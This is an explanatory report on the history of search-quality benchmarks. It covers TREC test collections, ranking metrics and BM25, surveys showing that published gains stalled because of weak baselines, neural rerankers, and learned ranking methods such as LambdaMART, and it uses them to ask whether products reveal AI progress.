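# What the history of search benchmarks shows about judging AI progress from products

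## The question, and how search quality is measured

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding the documents in a large collection that help a person who needs to know something. Web search engines are its best-known product. A search engine uses a ranking method, which takes a query and orders documents by how likely they are to help. Researchers have compared ranking methods in controlled experiments since the 1960s, so there is a long public record of how good the best methods were at a given date. Anyone can compare that record with what the public was using at the time.

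With that record, we can test the common practice of judging a technology's progress from its products. Someone who opens a search engine and sees much the same box and list of links as five years ago, with results that seem about as good, may conclude that the technology has stalled. Some people now reason the same way about AI from the assistants they use. The conclusion may be true, since surveys of published search experiments found a stretch of more than a decade without measurable gains, but we still need to check whether looking at the product would have revealed this.

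In this report, capability means what the best existing technique can do on a task, whether or not anyone sells that technique. A product is a system offered to the public, including its interface, data, advertising and safeguards. An indicator is something people observe in order to infer something they can't observe. The reasoning above uses the product as an indicator of capability.

### From a research result to what a user sees

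Several things have to happen before a better ranking method changes anyone's experience of search. Researchers have to show the gain, usually on a shared set of test queries. A company has to decide to deploy the method, and may decide against it because of cost, speed or revenue even when the results are better. Engineers have to combine it with existing components, such as spelling correction and spam filtering, and the gain may shrink because those components already handle some of the same cases. The web also changes, so the method works on different documents from the ones in the experiment. The interface determines how much of the difference appears on the screen, and users still have to notice it.

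In *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020), Google describes how it chooses which changes to deploy. It takes a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and shows human raters two results pages for each, the current one and one with the proposed change. It also tests changes on a small share of real users. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives the usual starting share as 0.1 per cent and lists some of what the company tracks: clicks, the number of queries, abandoned queries and the time before a click. In 2019 Google ran more than 17,000 of these live experiments and launched about 3,600 changes. In 2023 it ran 16,871 and launched 4,781.

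These counts show how many changes Google makes behind a page that looks the same from year to year, but they are little evidence of how much the results improved. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Launched 2,453 Changes In 2017* points out that a "change" can be a small design tweak, and that Google does not disclose how many changes affect the ranking algorithm. The number of launches nearly doubled between 2017 and 2023, but capability could have risen a great deal or hardly at all.

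Some of the work also goes into keeping search quality from falling. Sullivan attributes the thousands of changes made each year to constant changes in the web and in people's information needs. If low-quality pages multiply as fast as the ranking methods improve, a much stronger system gives users results of the same quality as before, and someone judging by those results would see no improvement.

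Google's *How we update Search to improve your results* says, "People using Search generally don't notice these updates", and adds that Google gets a little better with each one. The company has an obvious interest in claiming improvement but none in saying that people don't notice it, so the statement about noticing is easier to believe.

### What a valid indicator would have to do

A product can serve as an indicator of capability only if it improves or worsens when capability does, at about the same time and by a comparable amount, and otherwise stays the same.

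Products are a misleading guide to the direction of research progress if results get worse for users, say through more advertising or spam, while ranking methods improve. A constant delay is less of a problem, because anyone who knew that a product always trailed research by two years could allow for it. But if one technique takes two years to reach users and another takes ten, a quiet period in the product could reflect a slowdown in research at almost any earlier date, or no slowdown at all.

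The hardest requirement to check is that products and techniques improve by comparable amounts, because this needs a scale for both. A doubling of some laboratory score might correspond to a difference that users find obvious, or one they can't detect in a blind comparison. It is also easy to forget that the indicator should stay still when the techniques do. A redesigned page can make a search engine look new when its ranking hasn't changed, and an observer who only checks that products improved in the years when techniques did will count the redesign as a success for the indicator.

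Someone who infers a stall from an unchanged page assumes that a large rise in capability would have visibly changed the page. One well-documented case of a large rise with no visible change would refute that as a rule. It might still hold as a tendency, and the question would then be how strong the tendency is. Testing either version requires a measure of capability that is independent of the product.

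### TREC and the test collection

For search, that measure comes mostly from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Defense started in 1992. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* explained that TREC was needed because research groups had made no concerted effort, in some thirty years of experiments, to use the same data and measures, so nobody could compare results across systems. The data sets were also tiny. The Cranfield collection, a standard since the late 1960s, held 1,400 documents and 225 queries. Success at that scale did not show that a system would work in real use, which Harman saw as a major barrier to commercial adoption.

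Harman wanted a million documents of half a dozen kinds. *TREC*, a Language Log post by someone who helped assemble the collection, describes truckloads of nine-track tapes in incompatible formats and negotiations over distribution rights. The published set contained 1,077,909 documents from seven sources, and the first conference used 742,611 of them.

Commercial use was an aim of TREC from the start. NIST's *About TREC* lists speeding the transfer of technology from research labs into commercial products as one of the conference's four goals. It also reports that retrieval effectiveness roughly doubled in the first six years and that most commercial search engines include technology first developed in TREC, though this is the organiser's assessment of its own programme. Harman wrote, however, that the task was not concerned with interfaces or response time, and that the imagined user was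 a dedicated searcher willing to look at many documents. *Further reflections on TREC* (Sparck Jones, 2000) reviewed the first six conferences and found nearly all of the work cut off from genuine users, though for the valid purpose of controlled evaluation. This is a defect for anyone designing a search page, but it suits anyone trying to judge capability separately from product. It also means that a higher TREC score may not reflect an improvement that a web user would care about.

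In ad hoc retrieval, the basic TREC task, a system ranks a fixed set of documents for a query it has not seen before. To test this, researchers need a test collection, which consists of the documents, a set of "topics" and a list of relevance judgments. Topics are written statements of what somebody wants to know, from which each system makes its own query. For Topic 58 at the first conference, for example, a relevant document had to report an impending or ongoing rail strike and give its location and the state of the negotiations or mediation. Human assessors make the relevance judgments, recording which documents meet which topic.

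Judging everything is out of the question. With 742,611 documents and 100 topics, the first conference would have needed over 74 million judgments. TREC used a shortcut called pooling instead:

1. Each participating group runs its system on every topic and submits a ranked list of documents, called a run.
2. For each topic, NIST takes the top documents from many runs, commonly the top 100, and merges them into one pool without duplicates.
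3. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not.
4. When scoring, NIST treats every document outside the pool as not relevant.

The last step is risky because it is safe only if the pooled systems together found nearly all the relevant documents. That is more likely when the systems return different documents, as they did in 1992. The top-200 lists from that year's 33 ad hoc runs contributed an average of about 2,400 different documents per topic, out of a possible 6,600.

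To measure how much a system loses by not contributing to the pool, one can remove from the judgments every relevant document that only that system found, then score it again. Justin Zobel devised this test in 1998, and Soboroff and Awad (2026) report its results in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*. On the 1996 collection, the average run gained 0.5 per cent from having its own finds in the pool, and no run gained more than 3.5 per cent. On the 1994 collection, the average gain was 2.2 per cent. A new system whose results never entered the pool therefore gets nearly the same score as it would if they had.

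### Scoring a ranked list

Most of the scores are based on two quantities, precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Neither depends on the order of the results, which matters a great deal to someone reading from the top.

Average precision (AP) puts the order back in. Go down the list, stop at each relevant document, and work out the precision of the list up to that point. Then add up these values and divide by the number of relevant documents that exist for the query. Suppose there are three, and the system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th. At rank 1 the precision is 1/1, at rank 3 it is 2/3, and at rank 6 it is 3/6, so

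AP = (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

A perfect list, with the three documents in the top three places, scores 1. If the system had missed the third document, that document would contribute zero and the score would drop to 0.56. Losing the top place would lower the score just as much, since AP is also 0.56 with the documents at ranks 2, 3 and 6.

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all the queries in the collection. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), in *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, warn that a single system's AP commonly ranges from 0.1 on one query to 0.7 on another, and that scores usually vary less between systems on the same query than between queries for the same system. Much of the score therefore reflects how hard the queries are. A MAP of 0.25 means very little on its own, and is not necessarily worse than 0.35 on another collection. Scores can only be safely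 compared between systems tested on the same documents and queries.

AP also treats relevance as yes or no, and TREC counted a document as relevant if even one sentence was pertinent. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, objected that such scoring can hide the difference between a sloppy technique and an excellent one. Their alternative, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), uses grades, for instance from 0 for useless to 3 for highly relevant. It divides each document's grade by the logarithm of its rank (the top document keeps its full grade), adds up the results, and divides the total by the same sum for an ideal ordering. In their worked example, the first ten documents have the grades 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 0. The discounted sum is 9.61 and the ideal is 11.83, so the nDCG is 0.81. Manning and colleagues give a variant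 that turns the grades 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 1, 3 and 7, so that the best documents weigh more. nDCG figures from different papers are comparable only if both papers used the same variant.

### BM25, the standard yardstick

A score needs something to compare it with. In search research the usual baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat, is BM25, a formula from 1994. It scores a document by adding up one term for each word *t* of the query:

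score = Σ log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × tf / [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl)]

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The logarithm measures how rare the word is. In a collection of 525,000 documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about 8.6, and one that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of about 1.4.

The fraction limits how much a document can raise its score by repeating a word. Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and the constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, sets how quickly further occurrences add less. With k₁ at 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives 0.40, two give 0.57 and ten give 0.87, and the fraction never reaches 1.

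The expression in brackets after k₁ corrects for length, since long documents contain more of every word. In it, dl is the document's length, avdl is the average length in the collection, and b is a constant between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction), often around 0.75. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence in a document of twice the average length gives 0.28 instead of 0.40.

The BM25 formula uses only counts and two constants that people set by hand. It ignores word order and meaning, so a query for "car" will not find a document that only mentions automobiles. A common remedy is query expansion, which adds related words to the query before the final search. The usual automatic version runs the query once, assumes that the top five or ten documents are relevant, adds the words most characteristic of them and searches again. This improves results on average but can worsen them for difficult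 queries.

### Whether a 1999 collection can judge a modern system

Because the documents, topics and judgments stay fixed, a researcher can run a new method on an old collection and compare it with the systems of that time. The web can't be rerun this way. But assessors judged only documents pooled from the old systems' results, so a method that works differently might find good documents they never saw. Its score would then be too low, and a real advance would look like no progress.

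Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this on the TREC-8 collection from 1999. It has about 525,000 newspaper and government documents, 50 topics and 86,830 judgments. They ran three search models built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, along with BM25 with and without query expansion. They pooled the top 50 documents from each of these five runs and from each of 52 runs from 1999 that had never contributed to a pool. TREC assessors then read the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. Only 158 were relevant, and 18 of the topics gained no relevant documents.

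The table shows how little this changed. In a manual run, a person took part in the search by rewording the query or trying several. The ranks are out of 134 runs, 129 of them from 1999.

| Run | MAP, 1999 judgments | Rank | MAP, with new judgments | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best manual run, 1999 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.459 | 1 |
| Best automatic run, 1999 | 0.330 | 11 | 0.326 | 11 |
| BM25 with query expansion | 0.275 | 50 | 0.272 | 50 |
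| Transformer reranker | 0.273 | 52 | 0.272 | 51 |
| BM25 | 0.252 | 76 | 0.250 | 74 |

The two rankings of all 134 runs had a Kendall's tau of 0.993, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Choosing different assessors would have changed the ranking more than this.

The experiment supports the test collection as a measure of search quality, because the reranker's low score was not an artefact of missing judgments. The table does not show that search had failed to improve since 1999. The reranker, a model that reorders the top results of a BM25 search, had been trained on a different collection, and the researchers ran it only once, without tuning. Voorhees and colleagues note that other groups had got much higher scores from such models on the same documents with a larger set of topics, beating the best of the original participants on that set.

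The result does not extend to every old collection. TREC-8 had deep pools and several strong manual runs, which alone supplied 1,131 of its 4,728 known relevant documents. Soboroff and Awad explain that when pools are shallow for the size of the collection, one common type of document can fill them, which biases the judgments against systems that find other types. More judging also cannot stop researchers from adjusting a method, knowingly or not, until it does well on TREC-8's 50 topics, whose answers have been public for more than two decades. A fixed collection is therefore better protected against underrating new methods than against overrating them.

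### What TREC evaluates now

The main ad hoc task ran from 1992 to 1999. TREC has since split into tracks, each with its own task. The 2025 conference had ten tracks and 73 participating groups from 23 countries. Some tracks remain close to the original task, such as searching a video archive or a shop's catalogue. In one track, systems have to identify a film or book that somebody half remembers, possibly wrongly. Six of the ten include tasks in which the system writes text. The most popular track, with 23 groups, was on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and a language model uses and cites them to answer a question.

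Scoring such an answer takes more work than marking a document. Assessors list "nuggets", the facts or points a good answer must contain. They check whether each sentence of the answer cites a relevant document that supports it, then match the supported sentences to the nuggets. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that assessors check only whether the cited source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true, and that putting an answer's sentences in random order would not change its score.

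The larger loss is that judgments of generated answers can rarely be reused. Two systems that retrieve the same newspaper article can share one judgment of it, even twenty years apart, but two language models hardly ever write the same answer, so people have to read and judge each new system's answers. Soboroff and Awad call this a barrier to data-driven research, and for 2026 they planned a track called AutoJudge to test automated and semi-automated ways of assessing generated answers.

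## Surveys of published scores, 1992 to 2018

Plotting the best TREC score for each year would give a misleading picture of progress in search methods, because the topics changed every year. In the first two conferences, the topics were long and came with lists of related concepts. By the fourth, in 1995, each topic was a single sentence, which gave systems much less information.

Scores could also rise without any progress. Before the 1998 conference, the team behind SMART, Cornell University's search system, spent a year trying changes to its handling of word endings, phrases and titles, and found none worth adopting. The team reported in *The Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)*, edited by Voorhees and Harman (1999), that its lowest-scoring run that year still beat every run it had submitted the year before, and attributed this to easier topics.

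### The early gains

Researchers at Cornell got round the problem by running old versions of their own software, SMART. They ran each of the seven versions that had competed between 1992 and 1998 on all seven sets of topics. Voorhees and Harman published a graph of the results in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*. The 1998 version had a much higher MAP than the 1992 version on every set, and overall the scores had about doubled. A system that found three good documents for its top ten in 1992 would probably have found six for the same search in 1998.

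The documents and topics stayed the same along each line, so only the software can explain the rise. The gain also appears on the 1998 topics, which were new to every version, so it can't be explained solely by developers having seen the answers to the early topics before building the later versions. The experiment's main weakness is that it covers only one system, SMART. Voorhees and Harman treat it as representative because it was consistently among the better systems and others were comparable.

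The lines also flatten towards the end. Harman and Buckley (2009) write in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* that nearly all systems had levelled off by 1998. Some of the effort had moved to new tasks, such as searching the web or searching across languages, but after much discussion most researchers agreed that the cause was how much queries differ. The early techniques, better word weights and automatic query expansion, had raised the average by helping with most queries, while later ideas helped with some and hurt others.

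In SMART's 1998 results, the system scored higher on average with the full text of a topic than with its title alone, but the title alone scored higher on 19 of the 50 topics. On a topic called "dismantling Europe's arsenal", average precision was 0.001 with the title and 0.505 with the full text.

In the summer of 2003, 28 people from 12 organisations met to find out why searches failed. They ran seven leading systems and went through the results for 45 topics by hand, which took 11 to 40 person-hours per topic. Harman and Buckley report that all the systems tended to fail on a given topic for the same reason, even though they returned different documents. For well over half of the topics, the participants thought existing techniques should have been able to improve the results significantly, but nobody knew how to make a system choose the right technique for each query. So the flat averages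 don't mean the systems could no longer improve, though some researchers later argued that ranking formulas were already about as good as people at the task.

### Ten years without a trend

Nearly every paper on ranking in the next decade reported a gain, which made search appear to be still improving. In 2009 Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a survey of papers from SIGIR, the field's main conference, for 1998 to 2008, and from CIKM, another large conference, for 2004 to 2008. They found 108 papers with scores for ad hoc retrieval on TREC collections, 90 of them mainly about the quality of the results. They plotted each paper's baseline score and new method's score by year, next to the scores of the runs that groups had originally submitted to TREC.

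Published scores on the collections for the main ad hoc task showed no upward trend. For ten years, most stayed in the range of the upper half of the original TREC runs. Even in 2008, many new results were below the original median. Only three papers reported a score higher than the best automatic run from the original conference.

The best of a hundred or so runs is a hard standard to meet, since its score is probably due partly to luck. Armstrong and colleagues accept this, but point out that later researchers had years of extra time and could study the topics and judgments in advance, which the original participants could not. They also compared published results with Terrier, a free, downloadable search engine, which avoids the problem of a lucky winner. Terrier scored 0.248 on the TREC-7 collection using BM25 and query expansion, and only four results published on that collection after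 Terrier's release in 2005 were higher.

One reason the field missed this is that researchers rarely used the same data. The survey covered 11 basic collections, but the 108 papers had turned them into 83 different ones by leaving out documents or combining topics from different years. A reviewer who saw a MAP of 0.23 on one of these variants could compare it only with the baseline in the same paper. In *Improvements that don't add up*, the full-length version of the survey, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) blame the habit of reporting only one's own experiments for letting the lack of overall improvement go unnoticed.

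The same survey found progress on one task, web topic distillation, which TREC ran in 2003. In this task, a system has to find the most useful sites on a broad subject. Published scores kept rising, which means the survey's plots could show improvement when there was some. The survey's conclusion that scores had stalled is therefore limited to searching fixed collections with general topics, mostly in news and government documents. Scores on the newer web task were still improving during some of the same years.

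*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) argues that many readers took the survey to show more than it did. The highest TREC scores usually came from systems that used the full text of each topic, while many of the later papers used only the title, which is closer to what people type into a search box. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the plots for titles alone, several papers beat the best original title-only score on every collection they examined, and most of the papers did so on two of the collections.

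SMART's 1998 runs give a rough idea of how much query length matters. Its MAP on the TREC-7 topics was 0.233 with titles and 0.267 with the full text, a difference of about 15 per cent, which is enough to make a modest improvement look like a failure. Terrier's 0.248 also came from titles plus descriptions, so some of the papers it beat used less text. Allowing for this, "no improvement" is too strong a summary of the decade, but a gain that appears or disappears with query length is still small next to the doubling of the 1990s.

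### Weak baselines and overlapping gains

Dozens of papers reported statistically significant gains, and there is no need to suppose that anyone made the numbers up. The survey does not explain what happened to those gains.

Much of the answer is that researchers compared their methods with weak baselines, which were clearly worse than the best methods available at the time. A typical weak baseline left out query expansion, which raised the average score of each group's system by 10 to 20 per cent at the 2003 workshop. Researchers who test a new idea against an engine without expansion can therefore report a gain of 10 per cent and still score below an ordinary engine with it.

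This does harm because two techniques often solve the same problem, so a new idea may add less to a good engine than to a weak one. If the gains were additive, the harm would be small, and someone could build a much better system by combining the ideas from all the papers.

In an invented example, ten documents in a collection are relevant to a query about cars, and a plain word-matching engine puts four of them in its top twenty. One group adds a thesaurus to this engine, finds three more documents that say "automobile" instead of "car", and reports a gain of 75 per cent. A second group adds query expansion to the same plain engine, finds four more, and reports a gain of 100 per cent. An engine with both techniques finds eight documents, because three of the four that query expansion adds are the ones the thesaurus found. Adding the two gains together would give eleven, one more than the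 number of relevant documents. A third group then adds its own technique to the plain engine, finds two more documents, and reports a gain of 50 per cent. All three reported gains are correct, but the third technique adds nothing to the combined engine, which already finds both of those documents.

Armstrong's group tested how often this happens by switching standard techniques on and off in a single search engine. According to Kharazmi and colleagues' summary, the gains were additive on average, though each technique's value depended on which others were in use.

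Kharazmi's group got a much worse result with newer techniques and many more baselines. They studied diversification, which reorders results to cover the different things a query might mean. They took 71 undiversified runs that research groups had submitted to TREC's web track between 2009 and 2011 and sorted them by score into 19 weak, 42 medium and 10 strong. Then they applied nine versions of diversification to every run.

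Three of the versions used TREC's own list of the subtopics of each query, which a real search engine wouldn't have. Even with this help, the most successful of them significantly improved 18 of the weak runs, 29 of the medium ones and only 3 of the strong ones. The other six versions didn't significantly improve any strong run, and five made between two and eight of the ten strong runs significantly worse. The strong runs still had room to improve, since a perfect reordering of the same documents would have scored 24 per cent higher on average.

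The diversification result comes from only ten strong runs and covers only one kind of technique. But Kharazmi and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at a method for searching short social media posts, which another group had tested on thirty baselines. They also looked at seven SIGIR papers from 2010 to 2012 that proposed diversification methods, and none used a baseline that would have counted as strong.

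The surveys suggest that weak baselines became more of a problem as search got better. In the early 1990s, a technique such as query expansion had such a large effect that it would have helped almost any engine. Once the typical gain is a few per cent, comparison with a weak baseline can produce all of it.

### Neural rankers on the Robust04 collection

In the 2010s researchers began to rank documents with neural networks and soon reported large gains. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Lin questioned whether these gains were real. His test collection, Robust04, came from a 2004 TREC track and has 249 usable topics and mostly news articles. For his baseline, he carefully tuned BM25 with RM3, an established form of automatic query expansion.

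Lin compared this baseline with two neural papers from the previous two months, without naming them. The first reported a MAP of 0.297 for its best neural model, against 0.287 for its own version of query expansion. Lin's tuned baseline also scored 0.297. The second paper reported 0.272, against 0.250 for the better of its baselines, which it called very strong. Lin's baseline scored 0.299 under the same conditions.

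His main explanation is that researchers put less effort into tuning a baseline than their own method, because every improvement to the baseline makes their own result look smaller. He doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. Different programs described as using BM25 can also give noticeably different results, depending on dozens of small decisions about things like word endings and punctuation.

Lin acknowledged that two papers chosen by a critic can't establish how common the problem is. The following year, he and three colleagues counted cases in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019). They searched eleven journals and conferences for papers from 2005 to 2018 that had used Robust04, found 109 with usable scores, and took the best score from each. The table compares these scores with the runs submitted in 2004, which had a best MAP of 0.333 and a median of 0.258,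 and with BM25 plus RM3 at its default settings.

| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 run | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median 2004 run | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned BM25 with RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result above the best 2004 run | 6 (5.5%) | 0 |
| Highest MAP | 0.3686 | 0.3278 |

There was again no obvious upward trend. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper on merging the rankings of several systems, and no paper from the following nine years came close.

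The objection about title-only queries has less force here. Yang and colleagues took their median from 2004 runs that used only the titles, so a later paper that used more of the text would have had an advantage. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or theory, not high scores, which makes the share of low results look worse than it should. But it is harder to explain why the highest scores didn't rise, because a few papers with better methods would have been enough to raise them, and nobody published one in nine years.

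Yang and colleagues then tested whether neural models could add anything to a good baseline. They tuned BM25 with RM3 until it reached 0.3033, already higher than 86 of the 109 papers. Next they had five neural models rescore the documents it returned, and combined the two scores:

score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × baseline score

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neural model counts. The researchers chose α on one part of the topics and measured the result on another, rotating the parts so that every topic was used for testing.

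One model, DRMM, raised the MAP to 0.3152, a statistically significant gain even after correction for testing several models. The other four scored between 0.2995 and 0.3051, not significantly different from the baseline. DRMM's developers had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 over plain BM25. About half of that gain therefore remained on a much stronger baseline, although the comparison is approximate because the two experiments differ in other ways.

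The answer to Lin's question was mixed, because a neural model could make a real contribution but most of those tested did not. Yang and colleagues note that they used one software package's versions of the models and trained them only on the few relevance judgments that come with the collection. DRMM works largely from word matches and the rarity of words, as BM25 does, while most of the others are designed to match meanings. One possible interpretation, they write, is that TREC's judgments alone aren't enough to train a model to match meanings. Scores on these documents rose soon afterwards, when researchers used models already trained on large amounts of other text.

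### Mixed results from Europe

All of these surveys rely on TREC's English collections. CLEF, a European counterpart to TREC, ran similar tests in other European languages from 2000, and tests in which the query and documents were in different languages. In *CLEF 15th Birthday*, Ferro and Silvello (2014) looked for trends in CLEF's results up to 2009 and reached a more favourable conclusion.

To compare scores from different years, they took a system's average precision on each topic, subtracted the mean for all the systems and divided by the standard deviation:

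z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

They then converted z to a scale from 0 to 1, where the mean becomes 0.5. For example, if the mean on a topic is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10, a system that scores 0.40 has a z of 1 and a standardised score of 0.84.

For searches within one language, Ferro and Silvello describe a generally positive trend with many reversals. In Dutch, the best standardised score rose from 0.68 to 0.72 between 2001 and 2003, while the median fell from 0.53 to 0.47 as the number of runs grew. The highest single-language score came from a German run in 2000, the first year, for which a person spent 10 to 25 minutes on each query. Searches across languages showed clearer gains, and the best results tended to come from the later years. Ferro and Silvello attribute this largely to better dictionaries and translation tools. One of the best systems of 2009 owed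 much of its success to Google's translation service. In that case an existing product raised research scores, which is the reverse of the usual order.

However, the standardised scores are weak evidence about progress. Ferro and Silvello appear to have taken the mean and standard deviation for each topic from the runs submitted to that year's task. Such a score measures how far a system is ahead of its competitors. If every system became 20 per cent better from one year to the next, the standardised scores would hardly change.

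In one of the study's own cases, CLEF in 2005 reused a 2003 collection of documents in eight languages. The best system of 2005 did 16 per cent better than the best of 2003 in unadjusted scores, but very slightly worse in standardised scores. The unadjusted comparison is more informative here because the documents were the same and the topics came from the same set. It supports the claim that search across languages was improving. The study neither confirms nor refutes a plateau in searches within a single language.

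### What published scores leave out

Together, the surveys give fairly good evidence that published methods for searching old collections of English news improved little between about 1998 and 2018, and far less than the papers suggested. This finding covers only published research, and the companies that owned the largest search systems of those years published only some of their work.

The companies also had records of what millions of people searched for and which results they clicked, which researchers using TREC's news collections lacked. Lin deliberately excluded methods that depend on such records from his criticism. He found it believable that search companies had made impressive gains by training neural models on them. But he called such models unscientific, because academics cannot repeat the experiments and a rival company that could would be unlikely to publish the results. That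 may be a fair standard for a journal, but a method can work very well without meeting it.

The plots in these surveys would look the same whether a company had doubled the quality of its ranking between 1998 and 2018 by learning from clicks or had made no progress. Armstrong's figures describe how well university groups could search old newspapers. In 2010, someone might have concluded that search had stalled because a company's results page looked much as it had a few years earlier. The figures would have matched that conclusion but could not confirm it, because the company had its own methods and far more data.

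## Learned ranking on public datasets

The records that search companies held became more valuable in the 2000s, when researchers began to treat ranking as a machine-learning problem. BM25 has two constants, which a person can set by trying a few values. But besides its words, a web page can be judged by how many pages link to it, the wording of those links, the form of its address, and signs that it is spam. Metzler and Croft (2007) point out that even the number of links, or PageRank (a score for a page's importance based on its links), had proved difficult to add to the BM25 formula. Setting the weights for hundreds of such signals by hand is a very large job.

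In learned ranking, a program works out the weights from examples. People first grade some documents for each of many queries. Software describes each query-document pair by a list of numbers, called features. One feature might be the BM25 score, and another the number of links to the page. The program fits a function that combines the features into a single score, so that sorting by score puts higher-graded documents first. The features measure how well a document fits a query rather than which words the query contains, because new queries nearly always contain words missing from the training examples. The fitted function can therefore rank documents for queries that nobody has judged.

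### RankNet

Researchers at Microsoft published one of the first successful methods, RankNet, in 2005. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, explains how it learns from pairs of documents:

1. Take one query and two of its documents, i and j, where the judges gave i the higher grade.
2. A neural network computes a score for each document from its features, sᵢ and sⱼ.
3. Convert the difference between the scores into a probability that i belongs above j: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).
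4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far this probability is from the judges' verdict. Since they put i first, the loss is −log P.
5. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and go on to other pairs.

Suppose the network gives i a score of 2.0 and j a score of 1.0. The probability P is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If they were equal, the loss would be 0.69, so training would still push the scores apart. Training pushes each score with a strength of 1 − P, which is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the reversed one.

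RankNet uses the grades only to determine which document in a pair should come first, so it can also learn from simple preferences, such as a person's choice between two results.

### LambdaRank and LambdaMART

RankNet treats all pairs alike, so it mainly reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs, which can make a results page worse. If a query has two relevant documents, ranked 1st and 15th, the second is below 13 irrelevant documents, which makes 13 wrongly ordered pairs. Moving the two documents to ranks 4 and 10 reduces that number to 11, which RankNet would tend to count as an improvement. But the user loses the relevant result at the top, and nDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

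Training directly on nDCG poses a different problem. A small change in the scores usually leaves the documents in the same order, so nDCG stays the same and provides no information about how to adjust the program. nDCG changes abruptly when two documents do swap places.

LambdaRank, which Microsoft researchers published the year after RankNet, gets round this by keeping RankNet's pushes and changing their size. It sorts the documents by their current scores, works out how much nDCG would change if the two documents in a pair swapped places, and multiplies the push by that amount:

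push = |change in nDCG| × 1 / (1 + exp(sᵢ − sⱼ))

For example, suppose a highly relevant document has a gain of 7 and a useless one has a gain of 0. Swapping them at ranks 1 and 2 changes the unnormalised score by 7 × (1/log₂2 − 1/log₂3) = 2.58, while swapping them at ranks 9 and 10 changes it by only 0.084. If the difference between the model's scores for the two documents is the same in both cases, the pair at the top gets a push about 31 times as strong.

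The researchers had no proof that this procedure finds the best nDCG, so they tested it by moving the weights of trained models a little in random directions. According to Burges, if 459 random moves all lower nDCG, one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 directions would raise it. He reports that, by this kind of test, LambdaRank optimises nDCG. The training procedure also works for MAP and other scores if one replaces the change in nDCG with the change in the chosen score.

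LambdaMART uses the same pushes but replaces the neural network with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether more than 50 pages link to this one, and each path through the tests ends in a number. The program builds hundreds of trees in sequence, fitting each one to the pushes that the current scores produce and adding a fraction of its output to the scores. Unlike a weighted sum of the features, such a model can learn that a feature matters only in combination with others, for example that many links are a good sign unless the page looks like spam.

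### LETOR and the Yahoo! challenge

At first, outsiders could not check such results. Chapelle and Chang (2011) recall in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* that before 2007 there was no public dataset for comparing these methods, and that papers often used company-owned data. In April 2007 Microsoft Research Asia released LETOR, a package of ready-made features, relevance judgments and baselines that let researchers test a learning method without building a search engine.

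LETOR was small because it took much of its material from TREC. The third version had 575 queries on US government web pages, divided among six datasets, with 64 features for each document. *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets* (Qin and Liu, 2013) describes the fourth version, from 2009, which used about 2,500 queries from a TREC track. Chapelle and Chang considered the datasets too small to show reliably which of two algorithms was better. They cite SoftRank, an algorithm that beat a simpler method by 15.8 per cent on TREC data but only equalled it on a company's internal web search data. Anyone who followed only the public results would have seen an advance that did not carry over to the company's data.

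Yahoo! then released part of the data it used to train its own search engine: 36,251 queries, 883,000 documents and 700 features. Professional editors had graded each document from 0 to 4. The company withheld the queries, the web addresses and the meaning of the features, because competitors could have used them to copy its methods or train their own rankers.

The Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge ran from March to May 2010. Its organisers, Chapelle and Chang, counted 1,055 registered teams, 383 of which submitted at least one entry. In the main contest, teams had 19,944 training queries, and the final test used 6,983 others.

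The official measure was expected reciprocal rank (ERR). It assumes a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory document. If the user stops at rank 4, the search scores 1/4, and ERR averages this score over the ranks where the user might stop. A document with the top grade has a 15 in 16 chance of satisfying the user, and one with grade 1 has a 1 in 16 chance.

| Method | ERR on the test queries | Gain over text matching |
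|---|---|---|
| Text matching (an extension of BM25) | 0.4285 | |
| Linear learned ranker | 0.4368 | 1.9% |
| Organisers' boosted trees | 0.4620 | 7.8% |
| Winning entry | 0.4686 | 9.4% |

The winners, Burges and six colleagues at Microsoft, combined twelve models, eight of which were LambdaMART models. All the prize winners used ensembles of decision trees. The winning entry beat the organisers' own decision trees by only 1.4 per cent, and its lead over the second team was not statistically significant.

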